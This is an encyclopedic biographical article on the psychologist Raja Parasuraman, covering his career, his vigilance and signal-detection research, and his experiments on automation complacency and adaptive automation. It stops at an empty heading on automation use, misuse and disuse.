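# Raja Parasuraman: from vigilance research to the science of human-automation interaction

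## Training, university posts and public service, 1950–2015

Raja Parasuraman (1950–2015) was an Indian-born psychologist who trained in Britain and spent most of his career at two universities in and near Washington, D.C. He worked in human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines and systems and the design of those systems to suit people. He investigated why people miss rare signals, why they stop checking machines that usually work, and how much of a task designers should automate.

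Definitions of human factors vary in breadth. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the main American professional body, has adopted the International Ergonomics Association's definition and includes it in *Other Definitions of HF E*. This definition covers jobs, products and environments as well as machines, and gives the work two aims, the well-being of people and the performance of the whole system. In *Fellow Profile*, an autobiographical sketch for the society, Parasuraman defined human factors more briefly as psychological knowledge applied to the engineering of systems and workplaces. He noted that most of the society's members hold a degree in either psychology or engineering, and thought himself lucky to have trained in both.

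Parasuraman made his name studying automation, in which a machine performs a function that a person previously performed or could perform. An autopilot that holds an aircraft's height counts as automation because pilots used to do that by hand, but a jet engine does not, because no pilot ever supplied the thrust. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, opens with similar wording, credited to a 1998 National Research Council report and a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley.

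### From electrical engineering to psychology

Parasuraman was born in New Delhi on 2 August 1950 and went to school there and in Mumbai. He left India at 16 to attend a fee-paying English public school. According to the family obituary, Dignity Memorial's *Raja Parasuraman* (2015), he had come second in a nationwide scholastic competition and got the place because the winner's parents would not let their child go abroad. He had little money in the years that followed and took odd jobs, including cleaning cargo ships in Calais.

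Parasuraman read electrical engineering at Imperial College, London. He remembered the course as unusually broad for an engineering school, with lectures on communications, brain theory and quantum physics from teachers who included Colin Cherry, Dennis Gabor and Fritjof Capra. He knew little of human factors at this point, but the device he built for his final-year thesis changed his direction. He had to design and build a system for measuring the electrical signals of the human heart and brain, the electrocardiogram and the electroencephalogram (EEG). It had an analogue-to-digital converter, which turned the signals' continuously varying voltages into series of numbers, and a multiplexer, which let several signals share one channel.

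He began reading papers about the signals and found that psychologists sometimes used them to gauge how attentive or alert a person was. That interested him more than the electronics. He graduated in 1972 with first-class honours and applied to the graduate programme in applied psychology at Aston University in Birmingham. The department there, under Tom Singleton, was then among the leading British centres for ergonomics.

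His mentor at Aston was the psychologist Roy Davies, and his doctoral research dealt with vigilance, the sustained watching for rare and unpredictable signals. He also continued his EEG recording, running EEG studies alongside behavioural ones. He later wrote that using both methods was one reason he went on, decades afterwards, to found neuroergonomics, his name for the study of the brain and behaviour at work. He wrote this with hindsight, while running a neuroergonomics centre, but he had used both methods from the start.

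After receiving his doctorate in 1976, Parasuraman taught for a year at Lanchester Polytechnic and another at Wolverhampton Polytechnic while looking for a post at a research university in Britain or the United States. Between 1976 and 1980 he applied to more than 50 universities, had 10 to 15 interviews, and received no offers. He was close to returning to engineering when Jack Beatty, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), offered him a part-time postdoctoral position. He started there in 1978 and, by his own dates, kept applying elsewhere without success for about two more years. He later wrote about these figures to encourage graduate students.

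### Los Angeles and Washington

Parasuraman stayed four years at UCLA, rising to assistant research professor. In 1980 Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher known for his work on cockpit automation, visited him while on sabbatical at NASA's Ames Research Center in northern California. Parasuraman wrote that his early work on people and automation owed a good deal to their conversations. Until then he had studied attention and vigilance. Wiener showed him that both mattered in the cockpit, since a pilot with a capable autopilot spends much of a flight watching for something to go wrong. Parasuraman then received research grants from NASA and began studying automation and air traffic control.

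In 1982, six years after his doctorate, he got his first tenure-track post, at the Catholic University of America in Washington. He stayed for 22 years and became a full professor. While there, he wrote the 1997 paper with Victor Riley on the misuse of automation and published the 2000 model, with Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, for deciding how much to automate.

Parasuraman was also building a community of researchers. In April 1994 he and Mustapha Mouloua held a conference in Rockville, Maryland, for people who studied the human side of automated systems. In *Raja Parasuraman, an Innovator in Human-Automation Interaction*, Chris Miller (2015) recalled that even the conference's title, which joined "human performance" to "automated systems", struck some people as a paradox, because not everyone then accepted that human performance mattered much once a machine was running the system.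 Miller had just finished a doctorate and had never heard of human factors before leaving graduate school. He remembered the speakers treating a design that failed its operators as close to a moral wrong, and he came away thinking of human factors as a calling.

The University of Central Florida's *Dr. Raja Parasuraman*, a biography on the website of his colleague Peter Hancock, describes two research programmes, one on people in human-machine systems and one on the neuroscience of attention, including how ageing and Alzheimer's disease affect it. His books covered both subjects. He published *The Psychology of Vigilance* in 1982, *Varieties of Attention* in 1984, a volume on brain potentials in 1990, *Automation and Human Performance* in 1996, *The Attentive Brain* in 1998, *Neuroergonomics* in 2007 and a book on the ageing brain in 2012. Pamela Greenwood, who collaborated with him for more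 than 30 years, recalled in *Remembering Raja*, a set of short tributes by Squire, Deaton and colleagues (2015), that they first studied the brain's electrical responses during attention tasks. They later moved on to Alzheimer's disease and normal ageing, and to mental training that might ease the effects of both.

### George Mason University and CENTEC

In 2004 Parasuraman moved to George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia, where he directed the graduate programme in human factors and applied cognition. His colleagues there included Deborah Boehm-Davis, who worked on aviation, and Carryl Baldwin, who worked on road safety and whom he married.

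On 15 July 2010, the university launched the Center of Excellence in Neuroergonomics, Technology, and Cognition (CENTEC), with Parasuraman as director. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded it for five years. George Mason University's *Neuroergonomics Lab* lists the methods: two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging, recordings of the brain's electrical responses, near-infrared measurement of blood oxygen in the brain, genetic assays, and weak electrical or magnetic stimulation through the scalp. Parasuraman had been recording the brain's electrical responses since Aston, but few human factors laboratories of an earlier generation would have owned the equipment for the other methods.

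In return, the centre was to do research and training that supported the Air Force's own development of technologies that people operate, according to Laskowski (2011) in *New Center Focuses on Neuroergonomic Research*. One early project studied how pilots and other operators learn to fly unmanned aircraft. Other work dealt with teams, interruptions, and genetic differences in how people make decisions. Parasuraman emphasised that the centre would train the next generation in the new methods.

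He sat on the editorial boards of several journals, and he edited a special issue of *NeuroImage* on neuroergonomics with James Christensen of the Air Force Research Laboratory and the neuroscientist Scott Grafton. According to George Mason University's *Mason's Parasuraman edits special issue of NeuroImage on neuroergonomics*, four of the 15 articles came from CENTEC scientists and two from the Air Force laboratory. The laboratory funded CENTEC, and their combined share of the issue is a sign that the new field was still small.

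### The National Research Council committee

Parasuraman also advised the US government. He belonged to the National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors from 2000 to 2007 and chaired it from 2001 to 2005. The council is the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body chartered by Congress to advise the federal government on science. According to Arizona State University's *Professor appointed as new chair of Board on Human-Systems Integration*, the council set up the committee in 1980 at the request of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

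The committee has since become a board with a new name. The National Academies' *Board on Human-Systems Integration* describes the board's present remit, which gives a fair idea of the committee's work. Members advise the sponsoring agencies on which basic research the field most needs, review what researchers know about chosen subjects, connect basic and applied researchers, try to interest scientists from outside the field, and answer sponsors' questions about their own research programmes. In 2003 the committee had 17 members, who came from psychology, industrial engineering, computer science, decision science and business schools.

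Two workshops from his years as chair illustrate the kinds of questions sponsors asked. The Office of Naval Research wanted to know whether the mathematical study of social networks could help with national security. A subgroup of the committee invited specialists to write and present papers, and Breiger, Carley and Pattison (2003) published more than twenty of them, with a summary, in *Dynamic Social Network Modeling and Analysis*. The Army Research Laboratory asked about "scalable" controls for military robots, meaning a common operator interface design that could serve different ground and air vehicles. Oron-Gilad (2005) wrote up that discussion in *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots*.

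Daniel Ilgen led the group that planned the Navy's workshop, and Peter Hancock led the group that planned the Army's. Parasuraman planned neither, but he oversaw the independent review of the Army report. He had to make certain that outside readers examined the draft under the council's rules and that the author considered their comments carefully. The work was procedural and reveals little about his own opinions.

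Parasuraman was one of four editors of a report with a review and guidelines for air traffic control. Miller also credited this work to the committee years, but the report appeared in 1998, two years before Parasuraman joined the committee. The council gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2008, according to Systems, Man & Cybernetics' *Raja's Life* (2015).

### Students, grants and honours

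Parasuraman wrote in a biographical sketch that he had supervised 25 doctoral and more than 50 master's students. The latest award in the sketch dates from 2010, so the final totals may well be higher. At least one of his doctoral students, Haneen Saqer, was still working with him in 2015. Former students remembered the stories he told in class. Peter Squire, who later became a programme officer at the Office of Naval Research, recalled in tributes written with colleagues that each class had one slide with photographs of researchers, and that Parasuraman would talk about who they were and what they had changed.

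Parasuraman also helped researchers who were not his students. In 1994 he agreed to review Victor Riley's dissertation, and he then proposed the joint paper that appeared in 1997. Miller, who had no degree in a related field and no connection with Parasuraman's laboratory, described similar help in Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015). Around 2000 Miller had begun to argue that people judge a machine's behaviour by the rules of manners they apply to one another. Some in the field laughed at the idea, but Parasuraman volunteered to reanalyse some of his existing data to test it, which gave Miller his first evidence. Miller also remembered being nervous when he brought Parasuraman a paper on the limits of the model Parasuraman had published with Sheridan and Wickens. Parasuraman discussed the limits freely and became a co-author of the paper.

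According to the University of Central Florida biography, his research drew more than $26 million in grants over his career. The military funders were the Air Force and Navy research offices, the Army Research Laboratory, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. He also received money from NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and private foundations. This mix of funders helps to explain why his later experiments involved drones and hidden roadside bombs while he also studied memory in old age.

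In 2004 the American Psychological Association's division for applied experimental and engineering psychology gave Parasuraman the Franklin V. Taylor Award for lifetime achievement. In 2006 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gave him the Paul M. Fitts Education Award for contributions to the education and training of human factors specialists. Papers he wrote with co-authors won the society's prize for the best article of the year in its journal, *Human Factors*, in 1997, 2001 and 2015.

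In 2010, 34 years after his doctorate on vigilance, he won the first Raymond S. Nickerson Award, for the best paper in a volume of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*. The paper was a vigilance study that tested how well people keep watch for threatening actions by others.

His fellowships, like his work, spanned psychology and ergonomics. The American Psychological Association and the American Psychological Society elected him a fellow in 1991, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1994, and the International Ergonomics Association in 2006.

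### Death and the accounts of his life

Parasuraman died in Falls Church, Virginia, on 22 March 2015, aged 64. He was still directing CENTEC, whose five-year Air Force grant had less than four months to run. Boehm-Davis, by then a dean at George Mason University, called him an incredible scholar in the university's *In Memoriam* and thought his mentoring of colleagues and students was perhaps more important. Later that year the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gave him its Jack A. Kraft Innovator Award, which is for taking human factors into new areas. The university's announcement, *Dr. Raja Parasuraman Receives 2015 Jack A. Kraft Innovator Award*, credited him with joining neuroscience to ergonomics and so prompting new university programmes in the United States, Europe and Asia.

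Most of what is in print about Parasuraman's life comes from people who worked with him. Miller was his co-author, and George Mason was his employer. The fullest scholarly appraisal is *Between Two Worlds*, by Hancock, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *Human Factors*. Carryl Baldwin was his widow. Hancock had shared two best-article prizes with him, and both Hancock and a third author, Joel Warm, had served on the National Research Council committee while Parasuraman chaired it. *Between Two Worlds* draws openly on personal experience as well as the published record, and concludes that his contributions were "unique, substantive, and seminal". Its authors' closeness to him makes them good witnesses to how he worked but less useful judges of how much his ideas have mattered. The experiments and the views of people who disagreed with him are better evidence of that.

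## Vigilance and the brain: why people miss rare signals

Psychologists began studying vigilance, Parasuraman's first subject, because of a military problem. During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. The crews were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

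Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Observers watched for two hours and had to report each double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review for designers of tank crews' work, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. This fall in the share of signals detected as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. Later researchers found it in many tasks, and it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

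Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that they were not simply slacking.

### Two ways of missing a signal

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or less willing to report doubtful ones. Early researchers mostly counted detections, which is not enough to separate these explanations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance around 1960, can separate them because it also uses false alarms, the reports of signals that were not there.

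In the theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more on average than non-signals, but both vary, so the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal.

Suppose an inspector sees 100 faulty parts and 1,000 good ones in the first half hour, and the same numbers in the second. The table gives the results at the start and for two different changes. The criterion is measured in standard deviations above the average good part.

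| | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Faults reported, of 100 | False alarms, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 3.0 | 2.0 | 84 | 23 |
| Second half hour, lower sensitivity | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 | 23 |
| Second half hour, stricter criterion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50 | 1 |

Detections fall from 84 to 50 either way, and only the false alarms differ. A researcher calculates d′ by converting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations and subtracting the second from the first. At the start, 84 per cent converts to +1 and 2.3 per cent to −2, so d′ is 3. With the stricter criterion, 50 per cent converts to 0 and about 0.1 per cent to −3, so d′ is still 3.

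An inspector who can no longer see the faults needs a clearer display or a rest, while one who has become too cautious may only need to know how common faults are. Caution can be a sensible response to experience. In 1978 the psychologist A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and argued that observers start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn the true rate.

### The conflict of the 1960s

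Donald Broadbent, a leading British psychologist of attention, told a symposium in 1961 that he suspected observers detected fewer signals as a watch went on because their criterion for reporting one changed. He and Margaret Gregory published experiments in 1963 and 1965 in which observers became stricter about reporting signals during a watch while their sensitivity (d′) held steady. The 1963 experiment was a weak test of the idea, though, because detections did not fall.

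Also in 1963, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported the opposite. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses, and d′ fell over time, whether the pauses were easy or hard to see. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that difficult sensory adjustments might explain the disagreement. Klein and Feltmate think this unlikely, because the difficulty of Broadbent and Gregory's tasks was in the middle of the range Mackworth and Taylor had covered.

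Jane Mackworth found a better clue in 1965. Using slightly brighter flashes as signals, she saw sensitivity (d′) fall when the background flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Still, a 1970 review by John Swets and Alfred Kristofferson listed more than ten studies that found no decline in sensitivity and a smaller number that did. Much of the evidence for a decline came from experiments with the moving clock hand. They urged researchers to work out which kinds of display caused it, and Parasuraman took up this question in his doctoral work with Roy Davies at Aston.

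### The taxonomy and the 1979 experiments

Parasuraman and Davies presented their answer at a NATO symposium in Italy in 1976 and published it the following year. They classified the tasks in earlier studies by their features and looked for features associated with a fall in d′. The fall depended on the kind of comparison people had to make and on the event rate, which is the number of events per minute, whether or not they are signals. Whether people watched or listened made no difference, and neither did the number of sources they had to monitor.

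In a successive task the observer has to compare each event with a standard held in memory, while a simultaneous task presents everything needed for the judgement at once. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes a display of digit pairs that can be used for either task. If the signal is a pair in which one digit is smaller than the other, the observer only has to compare the two. If both digits change size together, the observer has to remember how large they were before.

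Parasuraman and Davies concluded that sensitivity could decline only in successive tasks with a high event rate, roughly 24 events a minute or more, and did not always decline even then. In other tasks, people missed more signals because their criterion for reporting one had become stricter. In a paper prepared for the same symposium, Swets concluded from about 30 newer studies that a loss of sensitivity was "not very likely" with typical displays. After learning of Parasuraman's analysis, he added a footnote accepting that the conditions for a loss could still be sharply defined.

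Classifying other people's studies can mislead, because those studies differ in many ways at once. In 1979 Parasuraman published two experiments in *Science* that varied the critical features directly. In the first, four groups practiced and then listened for signals in three 15-minute blocks. Two groups had a simultaneous task, in which each event was a short burst of noise and a signal was a burst with a tone inside it. The other two had a successive task, in which every event was a tone and a signal was a slightly louder one. For each task, one group heard 15 events a minute and the other heard 30. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so an event was equally likely to be a signal in every group.

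After each event, the listeners rated their confidence on a four-point scale, which gave Parasuraman a more reliable estimate of sensitivity (d′) than yes-or-no answers would have. Detections and false alarms both declined in all four groups, as expected if the listeners were becoming more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate.

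Sensitivity might have held up in the simultaneous task because listeners had to pick a tone out of noise, not because the task spared their memory. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with three visual tasks and no noise. In each task, two lights flashed together. The signal in the successive task was a slight dimming of both lights. In one simultaneous task only one light dimmed, and in the other a small circle appeared in the centre of one light. Detections fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the successive one. Klein and Feltmate give the flash rate as 30 per second, which is probably a slip for 30 per minute, since nobody could judge 30 flashes in a second.

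The experiments show that the kind of task matters, but the reason is still open to debate. Klein and Feltmate doubt that memory is the critical difference. When every event is nearly the same tone, the nervous system may respond less and less to it, and this habituation would also weaken the response to a slightly louder tone. A tone inside a burst of noise resembles the other events much less, so the response to it might not weaken in the same way.

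### How the taxonomy fared

Parasuraman soon helped extend the list of vulnerable tasks. In 1983 he, Keith Nuechterlein and Qi Jiang showed people a stream of blurred digits and asked them to report every zero. Performance deteriorated within a few minutes, far sooner than in the Clock Test. By 1987 Parasuraman and his colleagues described signals that are hard to make out as the general condition for a loss of sensitivity, with fast events and demands on memory among its causes.

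In 1995, Judi See and colleagues, including Parasuraman's regular collaborator Joel Warm, published a larger test that drew on 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the variability in the scores. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with a mean effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. They also separated sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from symbolic ones, such as a particular digit. The table gives the mean loss for each combination, with the number of conditions in brackets.

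| Task and event rate | Sensory signals | Symbolic signals |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, low | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Simultaneous, high | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, low | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Successive, high | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

Sensitivity fell at least as much in simultaneous tasks with sensory signals as in successive ones, whereas the 1977 taxonomy predicts a substantial loss only in the bottom row. Some of the averages come from very few conditions, but the 30 in the simultaneous, high-rate group are hard to dismiss.

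In a further analysis, See and colleagues found that a faster event rate sharply increased the predicted loss in successive tasks with sensory signals, from near zero to about 1.0. Both of Parasuraman's successive tasks in 1979 were of this kind, so his finding held for the tasks he had tested, although he was wrong that the loss was confined to them. In *Neuroergonomics*, an appreciation of Parasuraman, Hancock (2019) writes that Parasuraman and Davies "essentially resolved the confusion" in the vigilance literature. That is too generous, but they did give later researchers a precise claim to test, which Broadbent and Jane Mackworth had not done.

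### Hard work or mindlessness?

In 1982, Davies and Parasuraman used resource theory to explain why memory should matter. The theory holds that people have limited mental capacity, and that prolonged attention uses it up faster than they can restore it. Successive tasks need more capacity because the observer has to keep the standard in mind, so any additional load should impair performance more in these tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, researchers found this effect for faster events, for events at irregular intervals and for signals in unpredictable places.

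Parasuraman later tested the idea by giving people a second task during a 20-minute watch for spatial signals. Sensitivity declined when the second task involved remembering locations, but not when it involved remembering other material. This suggested that people have several separate mental resources, and that the loss of sensitivity depends on which one the tasks share.

Other psychologists thought vigilance tasks demanded too little. In 1997 Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed that repetition makes observers "mindless", so they respond by routine and withdraw their attention. To encourage this, they reversed the usual instructions by asking people to respond to every ordinary event and hold back when a signal came.

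Warm and Parasuraman were among the researchers who directly tested the two accounts. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students act as inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Images of parts appeared 20 times a minute, and one in 20 was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for faulty parts, while the other half pressed it for good parts and did not respond to faulty ones, as in Robertson's version. If routine responding makes people mindless, the second group should have found the job less demanding.

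Detections declined in both groups, more steeply in the one given the standard version. The two groups gave almost identical ratings of mental workload, though only 16 people in each group rated it, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Both groups' ratings were near the top of the scale and far above those of students who had only sorted cards. Their stress scores did not differ significantly. In 2008 Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews used evidence of this kind to argue that vigilance is hard mental work and stressful.

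That conclusion convincingly describes how people experience a long watch, but it does not establish that they miss signals because their mental resources are depleted. Keeping one's mind on a dull screen can itself be tiring. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* sets out a rival, resource-control theory, in which observers struggle to keep their attention on the task and their minds wander, though they could still tell signals from non-signals if they attended. High workload ratings fit this theory as well as they fit Parasuraman's.

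### Does sensitivity really fall?

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many of the sensitivity losses measured in modern vigilance tasks, whose causes researchers had been debating, are not real. A stricter criterion should reduce both detections and false alarms, but people make hardly any false alarms in an easy or short task. If the inspector in the earlier example had seen only 40 good parts instead of 1,000, a stricter criterion would have cut false alarms only from about one to none. Detections would still have dropped, and a researcher could easily mistake that pattern for lower sensitivity.

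Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The second group also saw names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for signals and appeared as often as the signals did. Sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups when the researchers analysed every word together. When they compared the signals with only the other animal words, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer declined.

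Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument by Thomson's group had theoretical, methodological and procedural faults. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature. The group's criticism also applies less to Parasuraman's first 1979 experiment, which used confidence ratings, than to his second, which used a single key press. Anyone who attributes his results to an artefact would also have to explain why only one of the four groups lost sensitivity.

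In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani tried another method, varying the strength of the signals and measuring how the chance of a report rose with signal strength, early and late in the watch. A change in the curve's slope suggests a change in sensitivity, a sideways shift suggests a change in the criterion, and a failure to report even the strongest signals suggests lapses, moments when the observer is not attending at all. They found evidence of all three. But when Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to data from 553 people doing a different task, they found a stricter criterion and more lapses with no loss of sensitivity. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's observers had lost sensitivity because they had to keep a standard in memory, which is close to what Parasuraman had proposed more than 40 years earlier.

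Klein and Feltmate conclude that floor effects and lapses can make sensitivity seem to fall when it has not, but that this does not justify ruling out a real loss in every situation. They want researchers to repeat the kind of classification Parasuraman and See did, using methods that avoid these artefacts. This seems right. A stricter criterion is the best-supported part of the vigilance decrement, and a real loss of sensitivity is most plausible when the observer has to remember a standard while events come quickly.

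Outside the laboratory, an event may not be clearly a signal or a non-signal. In 2000, Parasuraman, Anthony Masalonis and Hancock proposed a "fuzzy" signal detection theory, in which an event can be a signal to some degree.

### From brain recordings to neuroergonomics

Lapses of attention are hard to identify from key presses alone. Someone who daydreams for a minute reports nothing, and in the data this looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. A brain recording might show what the person was doing in that minute. Parasuraman had recorded brain activity during vigilance tasks since his time at Aston, and he continued at UCLA with Jackson Beatty.

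Parasuraman, Richer and Beatty (1982), in *Detection and recognition*, played tones in noise to ten listeners. After each trial, the listeners rated how confident they were that a tone had occurred and identified it from two possible tones in one experiment and four in another. Electrodes recorded the brain's response to each sound. Three parts of that response varied in different ways with how well people detected a tone and how well they recognised it. The sample was small, but the recordings helped to separate detection from recognition, which overlap in time and could not be separated using the listeners' answers alone.

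Parasuraman named this approach neuroergonomics in the late 1990s. Hardy (2021), in *Neuroergonomics*, traces the word to a 1998 page on the website of the Catholic University laboratory. As a graduate student there, Hardy recorded brain responses while others worked with simulators for flying and air traffic control. *Why a Comprehensive Understanding of Mental Workload* (Mandrick, Chua and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Parasuraman borrowed a contrast from the philosopher Mario Bunge. He wrote that psychology and human factors had been "brainless" and neuroscience "mindless". He added that neuroscientists had taken little interest in how people function outside the laboratory, except in treating illness.

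Neuroergonomics was more a programme than a theory. In 2003, and again in the 2007 book he edited with Matthew Rizzo, Parasuraman wrote that no coherent body of neuroergonomic theory yet existed. Much of the work has gone into finding bodily signs of mental workload. In one experiment that Hardy describes, Hannes Devos and colleagues gave healthy older adults a memory task at three levels of difficulty. Their average workload ratings rose from 19.5 to 28.2 and then 50.9 out of 100. The ratings also correlated moderately with the P300, a brain response that appears about a third of a second after an event. A moderate correlation across a group is useful to a researcher, but it would be a poor basis for judging from moment to moment whether a particular pilot is overloaded.

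Later leaders of the field share some of this caution. Dehais, Karwowski and Ayaz (2020), in *Brain at Work and in Everyday Life as the Next Frontier*, compare measured workload to a thermometer that gives no absolute reading. They would prefer researchers to look for signs of specific failures, such as mind wandering or fixation on one instrument. A reliable sign of mind wandering would also help settle the dispute about lapses in vigilance.

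Hancock, who wrote about neuroergonomics with Parasuraman and strongly supports it, worries about what would happen if it worked well. A system that acted directly on brain signals could carry out a passing thought before the person had time to reject it, and with a weapon the result might be irreversible. It would also act faster on any signal it misread. Hancock cites lie detection as an application that is less accurate than its users might demand. People may also fear that employers or governments will read their minds, although present methods detect the state of the brain, not the content of private thoughts. Hancock recalls that these questions also concerned Parasuraman. Hancock proposes a charter of permitted and forbidden uses but doubts it would restrain anyone.

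## Complacency, misuse and disuse: how people supervise automation

A pilot supervising an autopilot watches for rare signals, as a radar observer does, but the software does most of the monitoring and the pilot has other work to do. In 1981 Earl Wiener asked whether "complacency" was a useful word for what can go wrong in this situation. NASA's incident-reporting system already used it as a category, for "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" when someone wrongly assumes all is well. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, criticized the term as still poorly defined and set out to measure complacency's effects. Complacency here means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, and so missing failures.

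### The 1993 experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple computer flight simulation with three tasks. In the tracking task, people used a joystick to hold a drifting circle in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level. In the monitoring task, they watched four temperature and pressure gauges and pressed a key whenever a pointer moved away from its normal position. In the first experiment, people did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges.

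The 1992 report describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. After ten minutes' practice at doing everything manually, they worked through four 30-minute sessions. The gauges showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to press the key before the fault cleared. The experimenters told people to concentrate on tracking and fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

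For half the participants, the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to do more harm because it should encourage what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that people form when they first meet a device and that repetition then strengthens.

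The results fitted the prediction. People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of its failures. People whose software had constant reliability caught about a third, although they had found over 75 per cent of malfunctions when they did the job by hand. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment the software detected nothing, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

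The variable group monitored better without doing worse at tracking or fuel management, or responding more slowly. More surprisingly, the constant group monitored equally well whether the software missed two or seven malfunctions in ten minutes. Monitoring therefore depended on whether reliability was constant rather than on how high it was, at least between these two levels.

In the second experiment people had only the gauges to watch. They caught the failures very efficiently, and did equally well whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Dull watching alone therefore did not produce the effect. People missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention, as is normal in a cockpit.

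Software that misses one fault in eight is far less reliable than anything an airline would buy, and the participants were not pilots. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman addressed the first problem by having the automation fail only once in a session. People with several tasks often missed the failure, especially when it came late in the session. To address the second problem, Parasuraman and his colleagues reported a small comparison using eight experienced pilots in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a Navy collection edited by Morrison (1993). The pilots found about 70 per cent of malfunctions by hand and about 55 per cent of the failures when supervising the software. Non-pilots' detection rates fell much further, so training and experience evidently reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

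Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also tried to measure who was most at risk of complacency. They built a questionnaire of 20 statements, each rated on a five-point scale, and gave the original version to 139 undergraduates, according to *Lessons Lost* (2021), a MITRE report on automation-induced complacency. The questionnaire measures "complacency potential", an attitude towards machines in general. A person who trusts machines may still check the gauges, so this attitude is not itself complacency.

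### Giving the task back: adaptive automation

If people stop checking because the software always does the job, one remedy is to have them do the job themselves now and then. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during operation depending on the situation or the operator's state. The trigger can be an event such as an attack, a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological measure of workload, or a model's prediction that performance will fall.

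In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two of these triggers over three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of their scores. People in a second group took over only if they had been monitoring badly. For a control group, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

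An early report of the work, in Morrison's collection, covered 18 non-pilots in three groups. All three groups caught about 35 per cent of failures during the first 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes after the software took over again, the two adaptive groups caught about 60 per cent and the control group about 30. The benefit then faded, but Parasuraman and his colleagues found that a second manual period restored it. Pilots showed the same pattern, with higher detection rates.

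Both triggers worked about equally well, so a designer could use a fixed timetable instead of measuring each operator. Parasuraman attributed the benefit of the manual spell to people's renewed involvement in the task. But people who took over the gauges also had to deal with every malfunction, including those the software would have fixed, and may have come to expect more of them. The experiment did not separate the two explanations. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Award Recipients*, the article won the society's 1997 best-article prize.

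Switching too often between manual and automated control can also hurt performance. In another study in Morrison's collection, by Brian Hilburn, Molloy and others with Parasuraman, either people or the computer could hand the tracking task to the software for two minutes at a time. In preliminary results, performance got worse as the number of switches rose, but less so when people chose when to switch. How long each cycle of automation should last was already a topic at the 1994 conference that Parasuraman and Mouloua organised. The book they edited from it includes a study by Scallen, Duley and Hancock (1994), *Pilot performance and preference for cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*.

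### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

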